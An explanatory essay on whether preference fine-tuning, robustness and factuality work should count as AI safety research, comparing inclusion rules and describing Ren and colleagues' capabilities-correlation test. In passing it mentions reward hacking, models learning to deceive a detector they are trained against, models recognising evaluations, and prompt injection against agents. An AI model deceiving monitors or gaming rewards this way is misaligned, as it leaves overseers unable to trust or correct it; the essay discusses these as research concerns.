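# Whether RLHF, robustness and other capability-linked work counts as AI safety research

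## The disputed work and why its label matters

AI safety research is, roughly, research that aims to stop AI systems from causing harm. Surveys of the field for funders, governments or newcomers usually include some work that also makes AI systems better products, such as training models on human preferences, getting them to follow instructions, making them robust, and getting them to produce fewer falsehoods. Whether this work counts as safety research is disputed. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes statistics on AI research, found no widely accepted standard for what counts and had to write its own.

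A 2022 paper shows why this work is hard to classify. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which gave the researchers a record of what to train against. Anthropic used these choices to train models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models were very helpful and much less harmful. The larger ones also scored higher than versions without this training on all but one of the standard language tests used, and models that already specialised in Python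 wrote better code after the same training.

It is unclear whether an overview of AI safety should count this work. The researchers set out to make a model less harmful, measured harm and reduced it, which is a fair description of safety research. But the same training also produced a better product, and a company with no interest in safety would have wanted most of what they built. Bai and colleagues themselves saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

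One tempting way out is to count only the harmlessness half. There is something to this: the models that Anthropic trained purely for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into bad behaviour, so the harmlessness data did work of its own. In more recent practice, though, the halves are harder to pull apart. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI used in GPT-5. For each answer the model gives in training, automated graders produce a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product:

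*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer (*s* = 0) gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless answer gets little. To test the method, the OpenAI team trained two variants of one model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse suspect requests outright, and the other learned to help as far as the safety rules allowed. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the second variant gave safer answers to ambiguous requests, such as a question about computer security that could come from a student or an attacker. The two were about equally safe on plainly malicious requests. The second variant was also substantially more helpful. With a reward of this form, nobody can say which hours of the team's work improved safety and which improved helpfulness.

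### The terms

Researchers use the words in this dispute loosely. The meanings below are the ones that matter for drawing the boundary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | What a model can do across many tasks, usually summarised from its scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | One model beats another at law questions, school arithmetic and programming alike. |
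| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models | Every model that takes MMLU answers the same multiple-choice questions, and its score is the share it gets right. |
| Preference fine-tuning | Adjusting a trained model by means of comparisons between outputs; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method | People compare two draft replies to a complaint, and the developer shifts the model towards the kind they pick. |
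| Instruction-following | Doing what the user asked, within the limits the user set | Asked for five ideas of one line each, the model returns five lines and no essay. |
| Robustness | Holding up when inputs are unusual, or when someone has designed them to cause a failure | A driving system still recognises a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden. |
| Factuality | Stating what is true, or what a supplied source supports | A model that summarises a contract adds no clause that the contract lacks. |

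### How RLHF works

RLHF began with games and simulated robots rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to give a learning system goals that are hard to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They used these judgements to train agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move, though people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

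The version that became the template for chatbots came from OpenAI five years later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the language model GPT-3 into a model they named InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
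2. Reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which output they would prefer.
3. Optimisation. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so as to raise its scores. No human labelled anything at this stage.

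Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons. They can also drop the demonstrations, as Bai and colleagues did.

InstructGPT improved in several of the disputed areas at once. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models followed explicit limits in instructions more reliably. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A single training run can therefore appear under all three headings in an overview that lists alignment, instruction-following and factuality as separate areas of safety research.

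Preference fine-tuning had mixed effects on capability in those early models. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this drop an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training back in. Bai and colleagues found that scores fell for their small models but rose for their larger ones. Preference fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily raise every score, and the case for treating it as capability work needs more evidence than the 2022 test results.

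### How these areas got the safety label

The label is older than the chatbots. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to give machine-learning researchers something they could run experiments on. They put aside scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought encouraged needless speculation, and wrote about accidents: harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. It might

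- knock over a vase because that is the quicker route (negative side effects);
- switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking);
- have to tell litter from a lost phone when it cannot ask a person every time (scalable oversight);
- try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration);
- carry its office habits onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

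Robustness became part of AI safety research through that last item. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that machine learning already had a large literature on it, but argued that this existing engineering problem would matter more as systems gained autonomy. That is a good argument, but including robustness meant that the safety list overlapped from the start with ordinary research on making models work.

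Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) grouped a new list of problems under four headings. The first, robustness, covered both rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring meant detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment meant building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". Systemic safety meant using machine learning against dangers in an AI system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. They placed factuality and calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) under monitoring because a human supervisor has to know when to trust a model and when to overrule it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses both lists and considers the 2021 list broader because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

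Hendrycks and colleagues also set a condition that people who borrow their headings tend to omit. They focused on problems where greater capability could be expected to make safety worse, or that were otherwise likely to become harder during the decade. In 2021 truthfulness seemed to qualify, because they could cite evidence that larger language models repeated more misconceptions. A heading chosen on that basis needs rechecking whenever the models change.

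Preference fine-tuning came to be counted as safety research as much through shared authors and the word "alignment" as through either list. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 list, also co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from preferences. John Schulman co-wrote both lists and the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's alignment team ran the InstructGPT project and described it as aligning language models with their users, so the work was labelled alignment from the start. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers, which they did not equate with human values in general.

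The inherited classification is still in use. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a map of the field by two philosophers, places RLHF among the methods for reducing harm from current systems and treats robustness tests as part of understanding those systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety and capability are too entangled for such headings to be reliable. People prefer intelligent assistants, so a model that fits human preferences better may just be more intelligent. Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the 2021 list, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*.

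### What hangs on the label

The label matters because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the borders of a research field affect who works with whom, what newcomers must read, which researchers count as experts and whose concerns reach public debate. They expect these effects to grow as journals, conferences and funding bodies adopt those borders.

The label matters most clearly in funding. Grantmakers now run AI safety programmes, and they usually hope to pay for work that would not happen otherwise. Preference fine-tuning fits that aim poorly, since every developer of a commercial chatbot has its own reasons to do it. A funder who counts it as safety research may conclude that the field already has enough resources and fund something else, while problems with no commercial sponsor remain understaffed. If the label is too strict, a funder may pass over robustness work that no company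 would do to the standard a hospital or a power grid needs. The label can also mislead someone choosing a first job, because two posts described as "alignment" can involve very different daily work.

Public estimates of how much effort goes into AI safety research depend on what counts as safety. ETO had staff label research articles as safety or not according to its definition, used their labels to develop a classifier, and ran it on the English-language AI literature. The definition is "broad by design", and ETO asks readers to treat the figures as estimates. Under a narrower definition, fewer of the same articles would count as safety research.

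The label also matters for judging the claims companies make about themselves. Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues did their work, has since filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of that document, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one reader's judgement, but investors and regulators do have to work out what a company means by "safety" or "alignment". The words cover both the routine training that makes a chatbot saleable and work that would require the company to give something up. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when capability gains are presented as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

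### Three questions that people run together

Much of the heat in this dispute comes from treating three questions as one:

- Is the work useful?
- Does it reduce risk?
- Should an overview count it as safety research?

Usefulness is easy to establish in Anthropic's case, because crowdworkers preferred the models and the larger ones also did better on tests unrelated to harm.

RLHF's effect on risk is harder to judge. The models gave fewer harmful replies to people trying to elicit them, which is evidence of lower risk, although Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. The number of harmful replies also doesn't measure overall risk. As Ren and colleagues note, a more capable system is less likely to cause random accidents but can do more damage when used by someone who means harm. Researchers still disagree about the net effect of RLHF.

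Sensible rules for what counts as safety research give different answers about the same paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go by aim: a project is safety research if it is directed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. The harmlessness training easily meets that standard. Ren and colleagues want research goals that can be measured separately from general gains in capability. The training method is a poor candidate under that rule, because its authors advertise better scores on almost every language test. ETO's definition ordinarily includes alignment with human values and intentions, which favors counting the paper, but it also makes an article less likely to qualify if the article relies on benchmark gains to show its worth.

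Work can also bear on safety without being counted as AI safety research. ETO would probably leave out a general improvement in accuracy, while granting that accuracy has some bearing on robustness. It also leaves out research that uses AI to detect computer intrusions, which Hendrycks and colleagues list under systemic safety. The two sides disagree about what the list is for, though both could accept that detecting intrusions is useful and contributes to public safety.

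## Choosing a rule for what counts as safety research

Anyone who compiles an overview of AI safety needs an inclusion rule, which is a stated test for whether a piece of work belongs in it. Five are worth considering:

- Topic: is the work about something on an agreed list, such as robustness or interpretability (the study of how a model works inside)?
- Intention: did the researchers set out to prevent harm from AI?
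- Expected effect: will the work, on balance, make harm from AI less likely or less severe?
- Differential safety progress: does the work improve a safety property by more than greater general capability would have done by itself?
- Neglectedness: would companies have left the work undone?

The choice of rule matters most for the disputed areas. Published overviews mostly classify work by topic or intention. The other three rules come up mainly in arguments about what the field should do.

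### What real overviews include

ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Robustness, alignment, explainability, bias and monitoring qualify, but general gains in accuracy probably do not. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so even the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues might not count as AI safety research.

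*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. RLHF is its standard example of learning from feedback. For systems in conditions unlike their training, the survey usefully separates doing what people intended from keeping a skill. Its concern is the first. It cites an agent that learned a video game in which it collected a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and still ran to the end of the level, so it had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal. By contrast, a vision system that sees worse in fog has lost some of its skill. The distinction is less clear elsewhere in the survey, because its definition of robustness covers capabilities as well as objectives.

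The Singapore Consensus comes out of a conference of academics, AI companies and government institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) limited its scope to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept that wording and added a fourth area, societal resilience, to the original three (risk assessment, development and control), because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts to prevent them. Truthfulness and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) have their own headings. Policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars are out of scope.

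The word "merely" in this scope statement allows almost any work to count as safety research. RLHF, for example, usually makes a chatbot both more trustworthy and more useful, so the result isn't merely more powerful. The 2026 edition's working definition of alignment, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", is even looser and, taken literally, covers most software testing. Bengio and colleagues have a decent reason for this definition. Scientists can't yet say what goals or values, if any, today's models have, so in practice alignment researchers work on behaviour.

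The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks first, and then the research that bears on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept unreliable output, which it classes as a malfunction, but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. The same research on bias in language models was therefore within the report's scope one year and outside it the next. The stated reason for the change was to complement other assessments, including a United Nations panel, which is sensible for a report but would be a strange way to define a field.

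Two more overviews are lists of research directions. The Shallow Review 2025 is the third in a series of annual maps of technical safety work. It covers work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, and names instruction-following as one of five kinds of such work. It also has an entry for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Most AI companies do this after a model's initial training, and RLHF is the best-known method. The review's online *Methodology* page lists its exclusions, which include misuse, policy, general capability tests and automated cybersecurity. The other list is a 2025 taxonomy by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It places RLHF under value learning and has two headings for robustness, one for attacks and one for changed conditions. It also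 includes privacy and model theft, and briefly mentions fairness as a subject less associated with safety.

| Overview | Preference fine-tuning | Robustness | Factuality | Notable exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Yes, as alignment | Yes | Not listed by name | General accuracy and efficiency |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes, as learning from feedback | Yes | Yes, untruthful answers are a form of misalignment | Harm from misuse, except in passing |
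| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Yes, as a problem of specifying what people want | Yes, for general-purpose AI | Yes, under its own heading | Narrow systems, policy |
| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report* | Safety training only, as a safeguard | Yes, mainly against attacks | Yes, as unreliability | Bias, privacy, copyright |
| Shallow Review 2025 | Yes, as iterative alignment | Mainly attacks and wrong goals | Mainly lying and deception | Misuse, policy |
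| CHAI researcher's taxonomy | Yes, as value learning | Yes | Calibration and what a model "knows" | Fairness, mostly |

All six include preference fine-tuning in some form, which is awkward for anyone who thinks it is plainly capability work. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the overviews draw on one another. Song and colleagues built the first Singapore Consensus from an earlier *International AI Safety Report* and more than ten existing frameworks, and the Shallow Review lists both documents among related efforts. Once RLHF was on the early lists, removing it from later ones would have taken a deliberate decision.

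### Counting by topic

The case for a topic rule is that people can apply it consistently. Using a list of subjects doesn't require interviewing authors about their motives or forecasting each article's consequences, which nobody could do for a literature as large as the one ETO covers. Readers can also see what is on the list, even if they disagree with it. ETO turned its definition into simple tests, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged.

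Selecting papers by subject or keyword also picks up work that has little to do with harm. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They read the candidates and removed any that had no stated need for safe AI, were not mainly about AI or were tied to one narrow application, which left 383. The largest group of these still dealt with noise and outliers in data, for instance by making classifiers cope with wrongly labelled examples. Recurring terms in the abstracts include "food safety", "smart grid" and "bus system".

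Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this breadth as evidence that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safe technology, and that people can belong to it without worrying about human extinction. They have a point, and their filter for motivation strengthens it, but the result also reflects the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, where it often means only that a method tolerates messy data. *Methodology* reports that the Shallow Review had a similar problem with "alignment" and had to filter out papers about indexing sequences.

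Topic lists also disagree about neighbouring subjects. ETO's definition includes bias but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, while the CHAI researcher's taxonomy does the opposite. Neither choice follows from a principle that could be used to decide whether other subjects count.

### Counting by intention

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge whether a project counts as safety research by its aim. They defend this rule against two narrower ideas of the field, one that restricts it to catastrophes caused by future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's standard projects belong together and should help to reduce harm.

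Their case is strong on the first job. A philosopher asking whether intelligent agents would seek power has almost nothing in common with a statistician who detects unusual inputs, except that both hope to prevent harm. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would exclude much of its experimental work, since researchers experiment on present models with methods that apply to both small and large harms. When language models produce hate speech or bomb-making instructions, the underlying problem in both cases is the text they learned from. Treating the field as engineering would exclude the philosopher and most proposals for regulation.

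The rule also excludes work that may be valuable but whose main aim isn't to reduce harm. This includes research on whether an AI system's authority over people is legitimate, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI might enable new forms of political representation.

Their argument about the second job is much less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each idea of the field. The community that follows their rule ranks projects by how much each can be expected to reduce harm, and listens to experts on the same basis. The other two do the same but rule out some projects in advance. The first community would very likely do best. But "expected to reduce harm" is a different test from "aimed at reducing harm", since a project aimed at safety can achieve nothing and one aimed at a better product can prevent a good deal of harm.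 The comparison supports ranking work by its expected effect, but it gives little reason to decide by aim what counts as safety research. The dispute over RLHF is mostly about this difference between aim and expected effect. Their argument also doesn't consider capability side effects.

Stating a safety aim is also very easy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see this problem in the catastrophe-only view, under which two papers could report similar experiments and only the one whose authors discussed future systems would qualify. They call this gatekeeping. Yet their own rule has the same weakness. If two teams build the same reward model, and one describes it as harm reduction while the other describes it as a product improvement, only the first has done safety research under that rule. Compilers can't inspect motives, so in practice they rely on the aims stated in introductions, and authors who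 want safety funding know which aims to state.

The Shallow Review has the opposite difficulty. Its definition depends on intention, but in *Methodology* the compilers describe iterative alignment as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". If that is right, many people doing this work are not pursuing a safety agenda, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude them. The compilers presumably kept the entry because of its topic, since a review of the field without RLHF would look absurd.

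### Counting by expected effect on risk

If the purpose of safety research is to reduce risk, the natural rule is to count whatever work reduces it. Under this rule, a paper gets no credit for a fashionable introduction, while an engineer who prevents accidents by making an ordinary product more reliable gets full credit. Funders would value a list of research sorted this way.

None of the six overviews in the table sorts its entries this way. The Shallow Review comes closest, with its compilers' best guess at which known alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Because these guesses assume success, they leave out the hardest part of the question, which is whether the agenda will succeed.

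They also place each agenda on a grid by Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The grid doesn't rely on forecasts of an agenda's effects, and there are three reasons to avoid them. First, research has consequences that nobody foresees. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth. RLHF made models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks, and tools for looking inside a model can help people both inspect it and use it more effectively. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most current work as useless or harmful, while a colleague who expects gradual progress may welcome RLHF. Third, most machine-learning research is about narrow applications and doesn't fit either label.

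Ngo instead looks at the research itself, asking whether it deals with a model's worst or average behaviour, and how far it tries to understand what happens inside the model, as opposed to making the model work or describing what it does. These two traits form a grid. "Alignment research" is work near one corner, where people study a model's internal reasoning with the worst case in mind. "Capabilities research" is near the opposite corner, and its typical example is scaling up models. RLHF is one step from scaling on this grid. Adversarial robustness is also engineering, but it focuses on the worst case.

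A focus on worst-case behavior is a good criterion for safety research because companies have strong reasons to improve the average conversation, while serious harm tends to come from rare ones. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that one competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products already in use.

The preference for understanding is more speculative. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues note that almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, in which a model practises on attacks, whereas interpretability has seen little use in production systems. So far, engineers have contributed more of the safeguards that people rely on. This could change if future models learn to hide their worst behaviour from anyone who only watches what they do. Even then, the grid would sort papers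 by kind of work without measuring how much good they do.

One objection from inside the field, which goes further than Ngo's, is that no technical advance is safe in itself. An obedient AI system will help its user build a dangerous one, a truthful system will answer that user's questions correctly, and tools for understanding models speed up the development of new ones. Companies also turn safety advances into products almost at once, because a system that does what people want is easier to sell, so safety research nearly always brings powerful AI closer. On this view, faster progress isn't always worse, because a later breakthrough could be more abrupt if computing power piles up while researchers hold back. Researchers therefore have to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

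This is reasonable advice for researchers, but it seems too strong as a claim about all safety research. For example, Bengio and colleagues recommend in the Singapore Consensus that developers share filters that keep child abuse material and bioweapon protocols out of training data, partly because no developer gains from having such material. The filters may remove some useful knowledge from a model, but it's hard to see how they would speed up the development of a dangerous system. Some safety work is much easier to misuse than other work, and a rule can take account of that.

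The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) contains an argument based on a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Better equipment only means that the climber falls from higher up. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and if safety measures let it become more powerful before it does, then those measures make the disaster worse. The conclusion needs both assumptions. It fails if safety work can prevent the disaster, or limit the damage enough to offset the AI's added power. People who disagree about those assumptions will disagree about whether almost any successful safety project has a positive effect, and reading the project's results more carefully won't resolve their disagreement.

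Expected effect is the right standard for a funder who has weeks to spend on one grant. It is a poor inclusion rule for an overview with hundreds of entries, because the compiler would have to publish a forecast for each one, and most of those forecasts would be guesses.

### Counting by differential safety progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) start from the premise, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, that greater intelligence can prevent accidents but also make misuse more damaging. A method that raises a safety score by making the model smarter therefore has a mixed effect on overall safety.

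Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a starting model, A, with two later ones. Model B has a better safety score than A and the same general capability. Model C has a better safety score and more general capability. Only B is clearly safer than A, because C's added capability could either reduce or increase risk. They call the unintended increase in capability a "capabilities externality". They want safety researchers to measure it, report it next to the safety result, and show that the balance between the two has improved. More cautious researchers would try to keep general capability unchanged.

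Their worked example is anomaly detection, noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so a good detection score may only reflect a good classifier. But some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and those methods contribute something that general progress would not have.

This rule is the best available answer to the suspicion that safety research only relabels work that would have happened anyway, because it doesn't depend on researchers' motives and outsiders can repeat the measurements. It also affects the disputed areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models two years before Ren and colleagues did, and they would rather researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy,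 calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

They answer three objections, with mixed success.

The first objection is that some dangers appear only in capable models, so safety researchers must help to build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build the capable models, and that safety researchers have plenty of neglected work to do in the meantime. Their reply has held up fairly well. Safety testers now struggle with models that recognise when they are being tested, and they did not have to build those models to study the problem.

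Another objection comes from research teams that believe they have the purest motives and so must win the race to powerful AI. The reply is that a lasting lead is very doubtful, and that even a team with one might reduce risk just as well by putting more resources into safety research. This reply seems right, but it is unlikely to persuade such a team.

The last objection is that safety work creates false confidence, so companies release models sooner. They reply only that many companies currently lack credible safety efforts, and that the community should be on its guard in future. This reply is thin, because a method could change a company's decision to release a model without changing the model's test scores. The differential rule measures only effects on the model, so it does not capture this effect on release decisions.

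The rule is also hard to apply to work that has no score. In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against demanding that every project show a direct link to some failure, because accidents also have diffuse causes such as weak safety culture, competitive pressure and bad incentives. They are right, but research on those causes rarely produces a number to compare with a capability benchmark. A strict reading of the rule would exclude this research, so anyone compiling a list would need other grounds to include it.

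Hendrycks and Mazeika speak of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but nobody has established how many points on a reasoning test should cancel out one point on a test of harmful replies. Model B is an easy case because only one thing changed, but most real papers on RLHF describe models like model C.

They offered this as advice to researchers, not as a test of what an overview should include, and none of the overviews above uses it as one. Even ETO, which is wary of benchmark gains, does not ask authors to show that capability stayed the same.

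### Counting what companies would not do anyway

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers choose problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A problem is more likely to be neglected, they suggest, if

- it involves human values that markets ignore;
- most researchers lack the skills for it;
- it concerns rare disasters or the far future;
- the harm falls on outsiders;
- people do not consider it respectable.

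Advancing general capabilities, they add, is obviously not neglected.

One possible rule counts work as safety research only if companies would not do it anyway. This suits grantmakers who want to fund only work that would not happen otherwise. Under this rule, iterative alignment would be the first entry removed from the Shallow Review.

Companies can fail to solve a problem even when they badly want to. AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, are vulnerable to instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email. The *Singapore Consensus* describes reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, so every company that sells them has a reason to fix this vulnerability. But the *International AI Safety Report* found that the success rate of such attacks, as reported by developers, had fallen but was still relatively high. An overview that excluded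 this work because companies care about it would therefore omit an unsolved problem.

Neglect can also mean that developers don't use the research, rather than that too little research is done. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods. More papers on those methods would not have helped.

More strangely, if a safety technique is so good that every company adopts it, further research on it stops counting as safety research, even though the technique is as protective as before. An overview built on this rule would need revision whenever the market changed, and comparisons between years would mean very little.

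AI companies neglect many topics unrelated to safety, so a neglect rule can only filter work that another rule already counts as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it this way. A compiler who wants to help funders could mark the neglected entries instead of deleting the rest.

### Five invented papers

It helps to run some cases through all five rules. None of these papers exists.

- A better reward model. A chatbot company predicts its raters' choices more accurately and trains an assistant with the result. Harmful replies fall by a fifth, and scores in mathematics and programming rise. The introduction is about preventing harm.
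- A typo-robust classifier. A bank's software sorts customer emails, and now does so correctly when customers misspell words. Its accuracy on clean text is unchanged. The authors want to save staff time.
- A hallucination fix. A chatbot learns to check its statements against documents. It invents half as many facts, and its scores on general knowledge tests go up. The authors are worried about false medical advice.
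- A deception detector. University researchers read a model's internal activity and flag statements that conflict with what the model appears to represent as true. The model's answers stay the same.
- A faster optimiser. A new algorithm cuts the time needed to train any model by 20%. The authors write that cheaper training will let universities do more safety research.

The topic column below uses ETO's list, and the intention column takes authors at their word.

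| Paper | Topic | Intention | Expected effect | Differential progress | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward model | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Not shown | No |
| Typo-robust classifier | Yes | No | Negligible | Yes | No |
| Hallucination fix | Unclear | Yes | Probably good | Not shown | No |
| Deception detector | Yes | Yes | Probably good | Yes | Yes |
| Faster optimiser | No | Yes, on paper | Probably bad | No | No |

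The deception detector qualifies under every rule, but whether it is "probably good" depends on how developers use it. If a developer used its verdicts as a training signal, the model could learn to deceive in ways that the detector misses. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* cites research on how monitoring can become unreliable when developers optimise a system against the monitor's scores. The same paper could therefore reduce risk at one company and increase it at another.

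The optimiser shows why intention needs support from another rule. Its developers may sincerely want to help universities, but by that standard a cheaper graphics card meant to help them would also count as safety research. ETO sensibly requires the main subject of the work to bear "directly and proximately" on the safe operation of AI systems, so a hoped-for benefit several steps later would not be enough. ETO gives a new variant of gradient descent, the standard method for training models, as an example of work to exclude.

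The classifier is almost the opposite case. It is about robustness and has improved only robustness, so it passes the two rules based on the kind of improvement. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If the software fails, the only consequence is that someone at the bank has to forward an email. In a hospital or a power station, the same method might count as safety research by anyone's standard. The Singapore Consensus would exclude the bank's version because it is a narrow system, but it would exclude the power station's version for the same reason.

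How to classify the hallucination fix depends on which topic list the compiler uses. The Singapore Consensus gives truthfulness its own heading. ETO does not mention it, so two careful annotators could disagree without misreading the definition. One could argue that a chatbot that invents facts is failing at its intended function, and the other that fixing it is a general gain in accuracy.

The reward model is the hardest case and the most typical of the disputed work. Its topic and stated aim favour counting it, but the company would have built it anyway, so a funder has good reason not to fund it. A further experiment with the same assistant could easily change only the entry under differential progress. Harmful replies fell by a fifth while general capability rose, but the paper doesn't report how far they would have fallen in a model that was simply more capable.

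## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures general capability

It is hard to say how much of the safety gain in the reward-model example came from greater capability, but the same question is easier to answer for a benchmark. If developers can usually raise a safety score just by training a larger model, a higher score is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular. Ren and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to dozens of safety benchmarks.

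They wanted a measurement because arguments had settled little. On robustness, for example, one can argue that resisting attacks shouldn't make a model more capable, just as resisting poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. One can also argue that a model that copes with harder inputs generalises better, and that generalising is most of intelligence. Both arguments are plausible, and each turned out to fit some robustness benchmarks but not others.

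The paper has two versions. The one in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, covers 22 chat models and 24 base models (models that have had only their initial training). A longer version from December 2024 covers 26 chat models and 27 base models and gives fuller results. Most of the numbers differ only slightly between the two.

### The procedure

The test has six steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability benchmarks, and put them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
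2. Standardise each column. Subtract the column's average from every score and divide by the column's standard deviation, so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and the same spread.
3. Find the first principal component of the table, which is the set of benchmark weights that separates the models most.
4. Use those weights to give each model a single capability score.
5. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, and if necessary reverse its scale so that a higher score means a safer model.
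6. Compute the rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. This is the capabilities correlation.

The third step is the least familiar. With two benchmarks, one could draw each model as a dot on a chart. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud, and the first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. With twelve benchmarks the cloud has twelve dimensions, but the idea is the same. In symbols, the procedure chooses weights *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ that make the variance of the models' scores as large as possible, subject to

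*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₂² = 1

The condition is there because otherwise one could increase the variance for ever by using larger weights. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's standardised results on the twelve benchmarks, then

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

A plain average weights every benchmark equally. The principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others, which Ren and colleagues consider more principled. The choice may make little difference in practice. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same technique to five common capability benchmarks and found nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46.

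Among the chat models, scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral. Zero is the average for this set of models, so adding or removing models changes every model's score.

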